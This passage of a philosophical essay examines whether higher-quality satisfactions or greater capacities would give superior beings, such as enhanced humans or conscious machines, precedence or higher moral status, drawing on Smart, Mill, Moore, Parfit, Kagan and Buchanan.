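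Smart explains our revulsion at sadists by comparing it to conditioning. If we had received an electric shock whenever we tasted cheese as children, we would now find cheese disgusting. Sadists in our world nearly always do harm, so we have learned to dislike their state of mind and can't easily tell whether we dislike it for itself or for its effects.

This is a good explanation, but Smart could have applied it to the electrode operator as well. In our world, people who give themselves up to easy physical pleasures often end up sick, poor or useless to others, so we may have learned to despise the operator just as we learned to hate the sadist. We may also admire poetry and mathematics because of their good effects. Smart discounts the feeling that counts against hedonism in the sadist's case but accepts it in the operator's. Someone who shares both feelings needs a reason to treat them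 differently. One possible reason is that disgust at the operator survives careful thought about the harmless version of the case, but many people say the same about the sadist.

Smart also objects more generally that Moore's organic unities destroy the utilitarian character of his theory. W. D. Ross, a critic of utilitarianism, held that we have a duty to keep promises that doesn't depend only on the consequences. Moore could reach the same verdict by saying that a promise and its fulfillment form a whole with great value of its own. Moore treats punishment in a similar way. Suppose a man's wickedness is worth −10 and the pain of his punishment −5, but the two together have an additional value of 8. The total is then −7, which is better than the −10 of leaving him unpunished, so punishing him improves the world even if it deters nobody. A. C. Ewing made a similar point about Moore and Ross,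 but saw it as a way to reconcile utilitarianism with Ross's principles.

The complaint is fair when the organic unities include promises and punishments, because almost any moral rule could then be presented as a claim about good consequences. It is much weaker when the unity is a single state of mind, such as the enjoyment of a symphony. Someone can think higher satisfactions are organic unities and still judge every act by how much satisfaction it produces.

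### Who counts as happy

Smart suspects that part of our trouble with the electrode operator comes from the word "happy". He once bought a cable car ticket knowing that he would soon wish he hadn't, yet he would have been annoyed to be refused one. The operator's case is the reverse, because we know that we would be perfectly contented once we had started on the electrodes, but we are not contented now at the prospect. Similarly, Socrates might be contented as a fool, but he would be horrified to learn that he was about to become one.

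According to Smart, when we call someone happy, we say that he is fairly contented and often enjoys himself, and we also express a favorable attitude to that kind of enjoyment, including the prospect of having it ourselves. This is why Mill can call Socrates happier than a fool who enjoys himself more.

One might object that this makes "maximize happiness" nearly useless as a principle. If Mill and Bentham approve of different lives, they can both accept the principle and do opposite things. Smart admits that the principle is "doubly evaluative", since we have to decide what to call happiness before we commend the acts that produce it. He replies that "happiness" still has factual content, because it would be absurd to call someone happy if he were in constant pain or hardly ever enjoyed himself, however much we approved of his life.

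Smart's account also has trouble with his own example of the sadist. He says Moore would agree that the sadist is happy, and takes this to show that "happy" is not purely evaluative. But Moore had no favorable attitude to the sadist's enjoyment and would certainly not have wanted to share it. If Moore can still call the sadist happy, the word doesn't always express approval.

We can state the dispute about the electrode without deciding whether to call the operator "happy". Smart says there is no doubt that the operator would be contented and enjoying himself. Bentham and Mill could agree on how much he enjoys himself and still disagree about how good his life is.

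### Did Mill abandon hedonism?

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore argues that Mill cannot consistently be a hedonist and distinguish higher pleasures from lower ones. If only color were good, we would have no reason to prefer one color to another. Likewise, if only pleasure is good, we can prefer one pleasure to another only because there is more of it. Either Mill's higher pleasures are simply more pleasant, in which case he agrees with Bentham, or something besides pleasure makes them better, in which case he is not a hedonist.

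Crisp (1997) calls this "an alleged dilemma" in *Routledge philosophy guidebook to Mill on utilitarianism*, and West (2003) also defends Mill against his critics in *An Introduction to Mill's Utilitarian Ethics*. Smart's product suggests one defense. If *x* is zero, the product is zero, so the other qualities have no value by themselves and only affect how much a pleasure is worth. Similarly, a frame may make a painting more valuable even if nobody would want the frame on its own.

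Moore should have accepted this defense, because it relies on his own principle. Henry Sidgwick had argued that since nothing seems to be good without pleasure, pleasure must be the only good. Moore replied that other things might add value to a whole that contains pleasure even if they were worthless on their own. If that reply is sound, Moore cannot assume that whatever makes Mill's higher pleasures better must be good on its own.

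Still, the defense saves only part of hedonism. Mill can still say that pleasures, and freedom from pain, are the only things desirable as ends, but he can't agree with Bentham that their pleasantness alone determines how desirable they are. Some people use "hedonism" for the first claim and others for the second. Smart's label "quasi-ideal" avoids the need to choose between these uses.

### Do the judges only report their education?

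Mill's judges have learned to enjoy poetry and philosophy, so their preference for them is unsurprising. People who had spent ten years learning to appreciate wine might have ranked wine just as highly. Bentham disliked critics who set themselves up as judges of other people's pleasures, and he would probably have seen Mill's judges as critics of this kind.

Mill can reply that he has no better way to settle any question about pleasure. We can only find out which of two pains is more acute by asking people who have felt both, and Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, stresses that Mill gives the judges the same authority over quantity as over quality. Education doesn't disqualify a judge either, since most people who can read have also sunbathed and can compare the two, while someone who has never learned to read can't.

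The reply is partly reasonable, but Mill makes the test too easy to pass. When an educated man gives up poetry for cards, Mill suspects that he has lost the capacity for poetry and so is no longer competent to judge. If the only sign of this loss is that the man prefers cards, nobody's preference can ever count against poetry. Mill needs independent evidence of the loss. We could ask the man to read a poem and see whether he still enjoys it. If he does, and calmly goes back to his cards, his preference should count.

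Mill's evidence is also mostly about whole lives, but he is supposed to be comparing pleasures. I might refuse to give up all poetry forever in exchange for any number of good dinners, and still prefer dinner to a poem tonight. My refusal shows that I want some poetry in my life, which is a much weaker claim than Mill's. When I refuse to become a fool, I am judging the prospect by the desires I have now. Smart's remarks about the cable car suggest that such a refusal may be poor evidence of how good the fool's life would be once I was living it.

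Finally, it is doubtful that anyone knows both of the pleasures being compared in the way Mill requires. Socrates has enjoyed simple pleasures, but only with a philosopher's mind, so dozing in the sun wouldn't teach him what dozing is like for a sheep. And if there are pleasures that only a superior being can have, every human judge is like Mill's fool, who knows only his own side of the comparison.

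## Whether higher satisfactions give superior beings precedence

Smart asks whether someone who ranks a dissatisfied Socrates above a satisfied fool should also yield precedence to a superior being, but he doesn't set out an argument for yielding. It might run as follows:

1. Socrates' satisfactions are worth more than the fool's because of their quality, even when they are no more pleasant.
2. A superior being's satisfactions stand to ours as Socrates' stand to the fool's.
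3. More valuable satisfactions take precedence over less valuable ones.
4. Therefore, we should yield to the superior being.

A hedonist rejects the claim about Socrates, so this argument gives him no reason to yield, though he might still yield to a being that enjoyed life more than we do. A quasi-ideal utilitarian accepts the claim if Socrates enjoys himself to some extent, and an ideal utilitarian may accept it even if Socrates has no enjoyment at all. Both still need a reason to think that a superior being is to us as Socrates is to the fool, and that the better satisfaction should take precedence.

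### Is a more intelligent being a higher one?

Smart identifies his conscious machine by its intelligence and calls the engineered species only "higher". We can't infer the quality of their satisfactions from either description. Someone who finishes a sudoku in ten seconds doesn't get a higher pleasure from it than someone who needs an hour, and she may get hardly any. A machine could likewise prove great theorems and get no higher satisfaction from them than we get from tidying a drawer.

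Intelligence matters more when it gives a mind new things to enjoy. A listener who can follow only one melody misses most of a fugue, and a superior being might follow forty melodies at once. It might also grasp a long proof as a whole, where a mathematician must check it line by line. If we value music and understanding for their own sake, these look like higher satisfactions. But Moore would also consider the being's affections, and Rashdall its moral goodness, and greater intelligence doesn't guarantee either.

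Quality might also have a ceiling. Suppose that nothing can score above 10, and that the fool's satisfactions score 1, Socrates' 8 and the superior being's 9. The being's satisfactions are then higher than ours, but the gap between the being and Socrates is much smaller than the gap between Socrates and the fool. Some goods seem to work like this. Once you see why the square root of 2 can't be a fraction, a cleverer being doesn't understand this much better than you do, although it may connect the fact to more mathematics. It also isn't obvious that friendship between geniuses is better than friendship between ordinary people. Other goods, such as mathematical knowledge, have no visible limit, because there are always more theorems to learn.

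We should be suspicious of a ceiling set exactly at the human level. Smart asked where we should stop as he moved down from the philosopher to the beetle, and we can ask the same question moving up. If the philosopher's pleasures are better than the sheep's because they are more complex, we need a reason why even more complex pleasures wouldn't be better still. A ceiling somewhat above us is more believable, but it would still make Smart's comparison with Socrates misleading.

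Even a mind of very high quality may not enjoy anything. The table applies the formulas from Smart and Williams again. Here *x* is pleasantness, and the superior being scores 10 on each of its other qualities, *y* and *z*.

| State of mind | *x* | *y* | *z* | Mill | Moore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human philosopher enjoying a problem | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 24 |
| Superior being enjoying a problem slightly | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
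| Superior being without any joy | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Superior being in pain | −5 | 10 | 10 | −500 | −400 |

On Mill's formula, the brilliant but joyless being has nothing of value to protect, so a single contented philosopher comes before it. On Moore's formula, its state is worth 100, more than the combined 96 of four contented philosophers. Many people will take this as a reason to prefer Mill, but the formula probably makes Moore sound more extreme than he was. He thought that awareness of a symphony would be worth little in someone who felt nothing, so he could say that joyless brilliance is worth only 2 or 3.

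Both formulas also magnify the superior being's pain, as they did Socrates' misery. An argument based on higher satisfactions can't justify this, because the being in pain isn't experiencing those satisfactions. The same repair, multiplying only pleasures, makes its pain count as −5. The argument then gives precedence to the being's pleasures but not to its suffering, so its headache would matter no more than an equally bad human one.

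### Who could judge?

No human can be one of Mill's judges here, because none of us has experienced a superior being's satisfactions. That is true whether we think we are their equals or far below them. However, most adults have outgrown some childhood pleasures and learned to enjoy things they once found dull. This gives us some reason to think there are better satisfactions beyond ours, but we can't infer from it how much better they are.

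A superior being might be a competent judge if it had once been human. Suppose engineers enhance an adult woman, and she still remembers her earlier life. She reports that her new satisfactions are far better, and that she wouldn't give them up for any number of the old ones. A machine built from scratch couldn't give this kind of report, even if it had read many novels about human life.

A woman's report that she is glad she changed is evidence that she has gained higher satisfactions, like someone who has learned to love music. But she may only have acquired different desires, since Smart's electrode operator could say much the same, and so could Socrates once he had become a contented fool.

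She may also have lost the ability to enjoy what she is comparing, as Mill suspected of people who give up poetry. She might remember loving a song in which she now hears only four predictable chords. She would then be in a poor position to judge how good the song used to be for her, though she could still say what she prefers now. She also has an interest in the answer, because she gets more of whatever is scarce if her satisfactions come first.

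We could trust her more if the change were reversible. She might spend a year enhanced, return to her former state for a year, and then choose. Even then, after she returns she may remember only *that* her experiences seemed wonderful, as we sometimes remember that a dream seemed profound. But if she made the same choice in both states, and so did many other people who had nothing to gain by it, I would find it hard to dismiss them.

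Even a unanimous preference among Mill's judges would not establish precedence, because it shows only which life they would rather have, not whether one individual should go without so that another can have it. Mill's test also compares pleasures only within a single life. The judges prefer the higher pleasure to any quantity of the lower one "which their nature is capable of", and for a human that is perhaps 80 years' worth. They could agree that a higher pleasure is worth more than 80 years of a lower one without having any view about the lower pleasures of eight billion people.

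### Haydn and the oyster

A higher satisfaction could take precedence simply by having more weight. Suppose that quality makes one unit of a superior being's pleasure worth 25 units of ours. If the being and a human would enjoy a concert equally and there is one ticket, the being should get it. But if the choice is between the being and 30 humans who would each enjoy the concert as much, the humans should get it. Mill never draws this kind of conclusion about Socrates and the fool, but an act-utilitarian who ranks Socrates higher has to accept something like it, because if Socrates's enjoyment is worth more, giving him the last seat does more good.

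Lexical priority is much more drastic, because no number of humans could ever outweigh a superior being. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) distinguish two versions of this idea. One good is *strongly superior* to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other, which is what I have been calling lexical priority. It is *weakly superior* if some sufficiently large amount of it is better than any amount of the other. If a superior being's satisfactions are strongly superior to ours, a second of its mild amusement outweighs all the pleasure humans will ever have. If they are only weakly superior, it might take a century of its best experiences to outweigh that pleasure.

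Something like this is attractive in some cases, though it sounds absurd. One is a story by Roger Crisp, which BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reproduces. A soul in heaven is waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers it the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, be cheerful and popular, and die at 77. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. The soul asks for Haydn's life, but the angel can't get rid of the oyster's life and offers to make it as long as the soul likes.

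Suppose Haydn gets 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster gets 1. Over his 77 years Haydn gets 77,000 units, so the oyster's life contains more pleasure if it lasts longer than 77,000 years. Multiplying Haydn's pleasures by 100 for their quality only raises that threshold to 7.7 million years. If every year of the oyster's life adds the same value, no finite multiplier can explain why Haydn's life would be better however long the oyster lives.

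It isn't clear that Mill needs to give higher pleasures lexical priority. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, argues that Mill can deal with the oyster without it, because on his reading quality and quantity can be traded off against each other, as they can with wine. Someone who prefers one good bottle to ten bad ones needn't prefer it to a whole cellar of bad ones. On that view, though, a long enough oyster life might still be a problem.

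Our imagination may also mislead us. It is hard to think about millions of years in a warm bath without thinking of boredom, but the oyster is never bored. Derek Parfit thought this kind of doubt was not enough. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), he allows that we can't adequately imagine very large numbers, but replies that we can understand the belief that *no* number would be large enough.

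To apply the story to superior beings, we can put ourselves in the oyster's place. The angel now offers the soul either 77 years as a being who is to Haydn as Haydn is to the oyster, or Haydn's life for as long as the soul likes. A million years of writing symphonies, with no loss of health or interest, seems to me a very good offer. But I am as badly placed to judge as the oyster, which would presumably think well of its own life too.

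The soul is also choosing a life for itself, and choosing Haydn's takes nothing from any oyster. Someone could agree with the choice and still refuse to kill a million contented oysters so that Haydn could live another minute.

### Small steps down

The main argument against lexical priority relies on a series of small losses in quality, each made up for by more quantity. Suppose a superior being's satisfactions have a quality of 6 and ours have a quality of 1. A life of 300 years at quality 5 seems better than one of 100 years at quality 6, and 900 years at quality 4 seems better still. If we keep tripling the length each time quality falls by one, we reach 24,300 years at quality 1. If each step is an improvement, the last life is better than the first, so the superior being's satisfactions don't have lexical priority over ours. Anyone who thinks the steps are too large can use smaller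 ones.

Someone who believes in lexical priority has to reject at least one of the steps. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show in *Millian Superiorities* that one can do this without accepting the awkward conclusion that some quality has lexical priority over one just below it. They imagine three kinds of good object. A single object of the first kind is worth 5, of the second 3 and of the third 2, and each further object of the same kind adds half as much as the one before.

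| Kind of object | One | Two | Three | Four | Never reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 9.375 | 10 |
| Middle | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.625 | 6 |
| Worst | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 |

One of the best objects is worth 5, and no number of the worst objects is worth more than 4, so the best are strongly superior to the worst. But the best are not strongly superior to the middle objects, because three middle objects are worth more than one of the best. Nor are the middle objects strongly superior to the worst, because three of the worst are worth more than one middle object.

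Weak superiority can't be avoided in this way. Two of the best objects are worth 7.5, which no number of the middle ones can match, and two of the middle ones are worth 4.5, which no number of the worst can match. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that weak superiority must appear between neighbours somewhere in any such sequence, provided that we can rank all the options and the ranking is transitive. Suppose that enough A is better than any amount of C, and compare that much A with B. If it is better than any amount of B, then A is weakly superior to B. If it isn't, some amount of B is at least as good, and therefore better than any amount of C, so B is weakly superior to C. The same argument works for longer sequences.

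This puzzle could arise in practice with superior beings. If engineers enhance each generation slightly, they create a sequence that runs from us to the superior beings. Suppose that enough of the superior beings' satisfactions would outweigh any amount of ours. Then enough of some generation's satisfactions would outweigh any amount of their parents' satisfactions, even though the parents and children may differ by only a few points on an intelligence test.

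In the earlier paper, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could not agree on how to interpret their result. We could conclude that small steps never lead to a radical difference and give up superiority altogether, or we could accept that one thing can be weakly superior to another that is only slightly worse. In the later paper, they suggest that the answer may depend on the good. It seems wrong that enough pleasure of one intensity should outweigh any amount of slightly less intense pleasure. Such a result is less strange for a list of goods such as achievement and understanding. I think this helps the defender of superior beings only a little, since even an admirer of understanding will find such a result hard to believe about a parent and child.

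Another problem with the example of three objects is that it relies on additional objects of the same kind being worth less and less. This may be reasonable within a life, where a hundredth holiday might add less than the first. It is much harder to accept across lives, where a child's delight in a birthday party would add less to the world simply because other children elsewhere were enjoying theirs. Parfit objects that nobody could plausibly say this about misery. An additional life full of suffering is just as bad when many other people are suffering, and he sees no good reason to treat happiness differently.

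Weak superiority is the view that enough of the superior being's satisfactions outweigh any amount of ours. If every satisfaction keeps its full value, this view implies a harsher one, that no number of our satisfactions is better than even one of the superior being's. Suppose that a thousand of ours were better than one of its. Replacing each of its satisfactions with a thousand of ours would then always be an improvement, so a billion of ours would be better than a million of its. The same reasoning works for any number of its satisfactions, so no number of them could outweigh every amount of ours.

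### Losses that keep shrinking

In *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, Broome (2025) objects that arguments of this kind often assume that a series of losses must eventually reach the bottom. Suppose we start at a quality of 100 and accept a loss of 25 in return for enough extra quantity, then a loss of 12.5, then 6.25, and so on. At every stage there is a further loss we would accept, but quality never falls to 50, so if human satisfactions have a quality of 10, the series never reaches them.

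Broome thinks people confuse two claims. It may be true that, from any level, a greater quantity can make up for some loss, but it doesn't follow that there is one size of loss it can make up for at every level. He is writing about how many people exist and how well off they are, but the reasoning also applies to quality.

He is right that the first claim doesn't refute weak superiority. But engineers don't have to choose ever smaller steps. A series of generations from us to superior beings has a fixed number of steps, and one of them must cross the limit of 50. At that step, no number of satisfactions on the lower side can make up for the loss. Broome accepts this and thinks it shouldn't trouble us. The limit depends on the population we start from, so it need not mark the point where a new kind of being appears. That makes the result less mysterious, but I still find it hard to believe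 of any particular parent and child.

### Parfit on the best things in life

Parfit wanted to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. If we judge populations by their total happiness, then for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. He had earlier compared a Century of Ecstasy with a Drab Eternity whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes, and concluded that no length of the second would be as good for him as the first. In his 2016 paper, he defends the view that enough lives of high quality are better than any number of much less good ones, even though each lesser life keeps its full value.

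His answer to the argument from small steps is that most important comparisons are imprecise. Neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but they weren't precisely equal either, since a slightly greater Bach would not necessarily have been a greater genius than Einstein. When comparisons are imprecise, "not better than" isn't transitive. A career as a writer might not be better for you than one as a doctor, and the medical career might not be better than a slightly less successful writing career, but the more successful writing career is clearly better than the less successful one.

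Parfit imagines people who stop developing at 12, others who stop at 11, and so on down to people who remain newborn babies. Adult lives aren't lexically better than the lives of those who stop at 12, and there is no sharp break further down. Yet he thinks the best adult lives are lexically better than any life, however long, with only a baby's pleasures. He runs a similar series back through our evolutionary ancestors to some of the earliest sentient animals, whose pleasures were like those of lizards basking in the sun.

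This is a good answer if we are sure about the two ends of the series. Parfit says that an argument fails when its conclusion is harder to believe than the denial of one of its premises, and the claim about the baby seems more certain than any of the small steps. Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that the view still has objectionable implications. A simpler difficulty with superior beings is that we know only one end, because we have been babies, or at least looked after them, but nobody has been a superior being.

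Parfit wants to protect art, science, deep love and friendship, achievements such as bringing up children well, and moral goodness, all of which humans already have. Someone who thinks these are the best things there are can therefore put adult humans lexically above lizards without putting superior beings lexically above adult humans. A superior being might reply that we are like children who stopped developing at 30, and that there are better things we can't name. We can't rule this out, since a baby couldn't have named friendship, but we don't have to be as confident of it as we are that there are better things than a baby can name.

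Parfit also describes a world that looks rather like one with a few superior beings. Some people live at level 200, and a million times as many live at level 1. In a second world, everyone lives at level 2. The second world contains nearly twice as much well-being and divides it equally, but Parfit thinks it is worse, because nobody in it has any of the best things in life. This supports giving superior beings precedence only if our own lives are like those at levels 1 and 2, which he compares to the lives of one- and two-year-olds who never develop.

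He adds that someone could agree that the equal world is worse and still think we ought to bring it about, because doing so would give the same number of people more well-being and share it more fairly. This view would let us admire superior beings without giving them precedence, but Smart can't accept it because he is an act-utilitarian.

### Rashdall on race

Rashdall had already applied an argument of this kind to human beings. In *The Theory of Good and Evil* (1907), he claimed that the lower well-being of countless Chinese and Black people, and perhaps their existence, would have to be sacrificed so that a much smaller number of white people could live a higher life. He thought a higher life contained more good, so he could present the sacrifice as a duty under his principle of promoting the greatest quantity of good, which Skelton quotes in *Rashdall, Hastings* (2016).

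Arrhenius and Rabinowicz cite Rashdall's passage among early sources for the idea that one good can be superior to another, and describe it as having "a racist twist". This suggests that the idea is sound enough and that Rashdall added the racism, which is partly true. Ranking poetry above push-pin doesn't commit anyone to ranking the English above the Chinese, who by Rashdall's time had been writing poetry for well over two thousand years. Rashdall wrongly treated race as a sign of what people could enjoy. He also failed Mill's test, since he had lived only one of the lives he was comparing, the one he ranked higher.

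His own theory should also have made him hesitate. He valued moral goodness more than intellect or art, and people who sacrifice countless others to keep up a cultivated life do not obviously have much of it.

Correcting Rashdall's factual errors doesn't fully fix his argument. Some people can't enjoy poetry or philosophy because of a severe intellectual disability, and most of us would be appalled by a proposal to sacrifice their well-being so that a few philosophers could have a better seminar. If higher satisfactions had lexical priority, the proposal would be right even if the better seminar were its only benefit. That seems to me a strong reason to reject lexical priority between individuals, even for someone who would choose Haydn's life over any oyster's.

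A ranking that gives higher pleasures more weight is harder to dismiss. It would condemn the sacrifice in most cases, because the disabled people have so much to lose. But it could still give the philosophers the last concert ticket when both sides would enjoy the evening equally, whereas a hedonist would toss a coin. Someone who thinks the coin is fairer may still prefer Socrates' life for himself, but he doesn't really believe that Socrates' pleasures should count for more when someone else has to go without. He has no reason to give a superior being's pleasures extra weight in that situation either.

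## Whether superiority gives a higher moral status

Even if a superior being's satisfactions are worth more than ours, its headaches may be no worse than ours. If the being had a higher moral status, its pains would count for more too, even those that feel exactly like ours, because status belongs to the being itself and not to its satisfactions.

### One dose of painkiller

Suppose a human and a superior being are in equal pain, each with a badness of 10 for the one who feels it, and one dose of painkiller would completely relieve either of them. Under equal consideration of interests, the dose does 10 units of good in either case, so we may toss a coin. If the superior being has a status multiplier of 3, relieving its pain counts as 3 × 10 = 30, so it gets the dose. It would get the dose even if its pain were only 4, since 3 × 4 = 12 is still more than 10. If its pain were 10 and the same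 dose could relieve two humans instead, the superior being would still get it, because relieving the humans would count as only 20. Relieving three humans would count the same as relieving the superior being.

In these totals, the superior being's pain counts three times as much as the human's, but both feel a pain of 10. The superior being has no more at stake, and nobody feels the 20 units that the multiplier adds. If its pain really were 30, it would have more at stake than the human, and equal consideration would also favor it. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with this kind of multiplier a super-patient.

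Ron Sandler's *Enhancing Moral Status?* treats status as the kind of consideration something deserves, such as compassion, gratitude or respect for its rights, rather than as a multiplier. If engineers made mice cleverer and the mice then found ordinary handling stressful, we should handle them differently, but out of the same compassion, so their status wouldn't have changed. If engineers gave chimpanzees an adult human's ability to run their own lives, the chimpanzees would gain new rights, which Sandler counts as a rise in status. He thinks new capacities could in principle raise humans' status too, but it isn't obvious to him which ones would.

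*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) calls these two ideas weight-based and content-based gradation. An act-utilitarian like Smart can make sense only of the weight-based kind. He recognizes no separate category of rights that an improved being could gain, because he thinks rights matter only for their effects on welfare.

### Why the utilitarian total leaves out status

If an act changes two beings' welfare by *w*₁ and *w*₂, a utilitarian values the act at *w*₁ + *w*₂. Someone who believes in degrees of moral status values it at *s*₁*w*₁ + *s*₂*w*₂, where each *s* is a status multiplier. The standard utilitarian doesn't need *s*, because whatever affects how bad a pain is for the sufferer is already part of *w*. Someone with Smart's generalized benevolence wants the pain to stop because of what it is like to be in it, and learning that the sufferer is highly intelligent gives him no further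 reason to want this.

A person who uses multipliers can still rank outcomes and always choose the best one, but he no longer counts everybody for one. His arithmetic is the same as that of discounting species ethics, since weights of 3 for the superior being and 1 for us have the same effect as weights of 1 and one third. Unlike a defender of species ethics, though, he bases the weights on capacities that outsiders might also have, so he has to accept that outsiders count for more when they have more of those capacities.

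Multipliers can seem attractive because they limit what we would owe to large numbers of simple creatures. If insects are sentient, equal consideration might require great sacrifices from us. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reviews three recent books that bear on this worry. A multiplier of 0.001 for insects would make the sacrifices much smaller. But if our greater capacities give us a thousand times an insect's weight, a being with far greater capacities than ours might have a thousand times our weight. Elamrani calls this implication particularly troubling because such a being could have a legitimate claim to scarce resources even at humanity's expense.

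### Kagan's hierarchy

Shelly Kagan, who questioned Singer's "pain is pain", has developed the fullest alternative in his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, and summarizes it in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*. He rejects "unitarianism", his name for the view that every being that counts has the same status. He argues that the features that make a being count come in degrees, and that beings with more of those features should count for more unless something special prevents it. On his view, people have a higher status than animals because they have richer mental lives, though he also calls our treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

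A utilitarian can accept that the features behind moral status come in degrees and still deny that status does. Everyone who has enough of a feature can qualify for the same status. In many countries, for example, people can vote from the age of 18, and older voters get no extra votes. Even without a higher status, a being that can feel more has more influence on the utilitarian's total, because it has more to gain and lose.

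Kagan also argues from fairness in distribution, as Brouwer and van der Deijl explain in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (2020). Many people think we should give some priority to those who are worse off. Even a lucky mouse has much less welfare than most humans, so if mice counted equally, we would have to devote a great deal of effort to helping them. Kagan finds this absurd and concludes that mice count for less. Brouwer and van der Deijl reply that a mouse can gain very little from $10 worth of cheese, while a person might gain so much from a $10 malaria net that she should get the money even if we give priority to the worse off. The argument has even less force against a utilitarian who cares only about total welfare, because he gives the worse off no priority.

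Kagan appeals directly to intuition in answering people who reject all such principles of distribution. If a person and an animal both need help and have the same amount of welfare at stake, he is inclined to think it better to help the person.

Kagan accepts that his argument from the two thoughts applies equally to beings above us. He allows for "superior beings" with a higher status than ours, and finds the possibility humbling but not unacceptable. His other arguments are much less convincing when applied to such beings. Suppose superior beings have a welfare of 1,000, their worst-off members have 600, and we have 50. If we counted equally, a principle of priority for the worse off would require them to help us before their own worst off. Kagan should find this as absurd as buying cheese for mice, but most humans would probably think it reasonable.

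The intuition about equal stakes also weakens when we consider beings superior to us. Few people who imagine a human and a superior being in the same pain will feel drawn to favor the superior being. Kagan could say that self-interest distorts our judgment about beings above us. But we also benefit from the belief that animals count for less, so we should be equally suspicious of it.

### Counting a capacity twice

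Suppose a superior being can enjoy life five times as much as a human, and a medicine would give either of them one more year. The year is worth 10 units to the human and 50 to the superior being, so under equal consideration the superior being's year already counts five times as much. If its greater capacity for welfare also gives it a higher moral status, which multiplies the weight of its welfare by 5, its year counts as 250 units, or 25 times as much as the human's. In general, a being with *k* times our capacity would have *k* times as much at stake and get *k*² times the weight.

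Brouwer and van der Deijl object that this double counting seems unfair and unnecessary. They think the multiplier is even harder to justify when the capacity makes no difference to what is at stake. They imagine a villain who forces us to inflict a fixed amount of pain on either a human or an animal, and whichever one we choose will forget it immediately. They ask why it should matter that the human can appreciate fine art. We can ask the same about the painkiller, because the superior being may understand music that we can't follow, but that doesn't make its headache any worse.

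Kagan could avoid the double counting by basing status only on agency, although his account also includes the capacity for welfare. A machine with enormous plans and faint feelings would then have little at stake but a large multiplier. For a hedonist, this would not count any capacity twice, but it would be unclear why the machine's plans made its slight boredom matter more. If the boredom interrupted the plans, a desire theorist would already count the interruption as a loss of welfare.

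### What a sliding scale implies among humans

Humans also differ in how well they reason, plan and remember. If status rises smoothly with these capacities, it must differ among us. Suppose we score everyone's capacities, with 100 as the human average, and multiply the weight of each person's interests by their score divided by 100. Two patients score 95 and 105, and each has a pain of 10. Relieving the pain counts as 9.5 for the first and 10.5 for the second, so a doctor with one dose of painkiller ought to give it to the patient with the higher score. The interests of someone with a severe intellectual disability who scored 20 would count a fifth as much as the average person's.

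People have reasoned this way before. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) cites Aristotle's view that some humans were "natural slaves" because they couldn't deliberate or look ahead well enough to direct themselves. As with Rashdall's argument about race, correcting the factual errors is not enough to answer this reasoning, because most people think a doctor shouldn't favor the cleverer patient even when the test scores are accurate.

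Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. He is fairly comfortable saying that the differences between normal adults are real but trivial compared with the difference between a person and a fly. For those who aren't, he suggests judging moral rules by how well people with our limited knowledge and motivation could follow them. Since we would make many mistakes with a finely graded scale, the best rules would probably recognize no more than about half a dozen levels of status, with all normal adults on the same level. We might have to add a few more levels if we ever met superior beings.

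An act-utilitarian can't use this solution as it stands, because it relies on rules. If he accepted a sliding scale, he could use Kagan's levels as a rule of thumb when he didn't know the patients' scores. But once he knew that they scored 95 and 105, he would have to give the dose to the one who scored 105.

Kagan appeals to what he calls modal personhood to explain the moral status of people with severe disabilities. A human who could have been a person has a higher status than an animal with the same abilities, though perhaps a lower one than ours. This idea has an odd consequence for engineered superhumans. Suppose a clinic can enhance embryos, and one couple uses it for their daughter but not for their son. The son could have been a superior being. If what someone could have been raises their status, he should have some of his sister's extra status even though he was never enhanced.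 Kagan would need to explain why a being gains status if it could have been a person but not if it could have been superhuman.

### Buchanan's threshold

In a 2009 argument, Allen Buchanan tried to rank humans above animals without ranking some humans above others or placing any being above us. Agar quotes and criticizes the argument in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*. Buchanan favors a Kantian account, on which persons have their moral status because they can respond to reasons and hold each other accountable. Everyone with this capacity has the same status, however much of it they have. Engineers who improved a person's reasoning would therefore produce an enhanced person, not a "post-person" with a higher moral status than persons have.

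The table compares four views using invented multipliers. These simplify Buchanan's view, since he thinks persons are inviolable and not just that their welfare has more weight.

| View | Animal scoring 20 | Human scoring 95 | Human scoring 105 | Superior being scoring 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal consideration | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sliding scale | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 3 |
| Buchanan: no threshold above personhood | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
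| Agar: another threshold above personhood | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A utilitarian will object to Buchanan's starting point, because a toothache is bad whether or not the sufferer can give reasons. But even someone who accepts it may still doubt that the capacity to give reasons is all or nothing. DeGrazia points out that a well-trained dog is slightly accountable for its behavior, and so is a small child who knows not to hit other children. He imagines post-persons in the year 2145 who are impartial whenever they should be, judge as well under stress as at leisure, and regard weakness of will as a psychological disorder. To them, we would look like haphazard moral agents. DeGrazia thinks they would be about as justified in ranking themselves above us as we are in ranking ourselves above animals.

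Buchanan replies that such beings would be more admirable than we are but wouldn't have a higher moral status. If someone can respond to reasons, we have to reason with them and can't simply manipulate them, and he doesn't see how a greater ability to respond could create another difference this important. He also thinks DeGrazia must accept either that status rises with every increase in accountability, which gives us the sliding scale again, or that there is another threshold, which DeGrazia hasn't identified.

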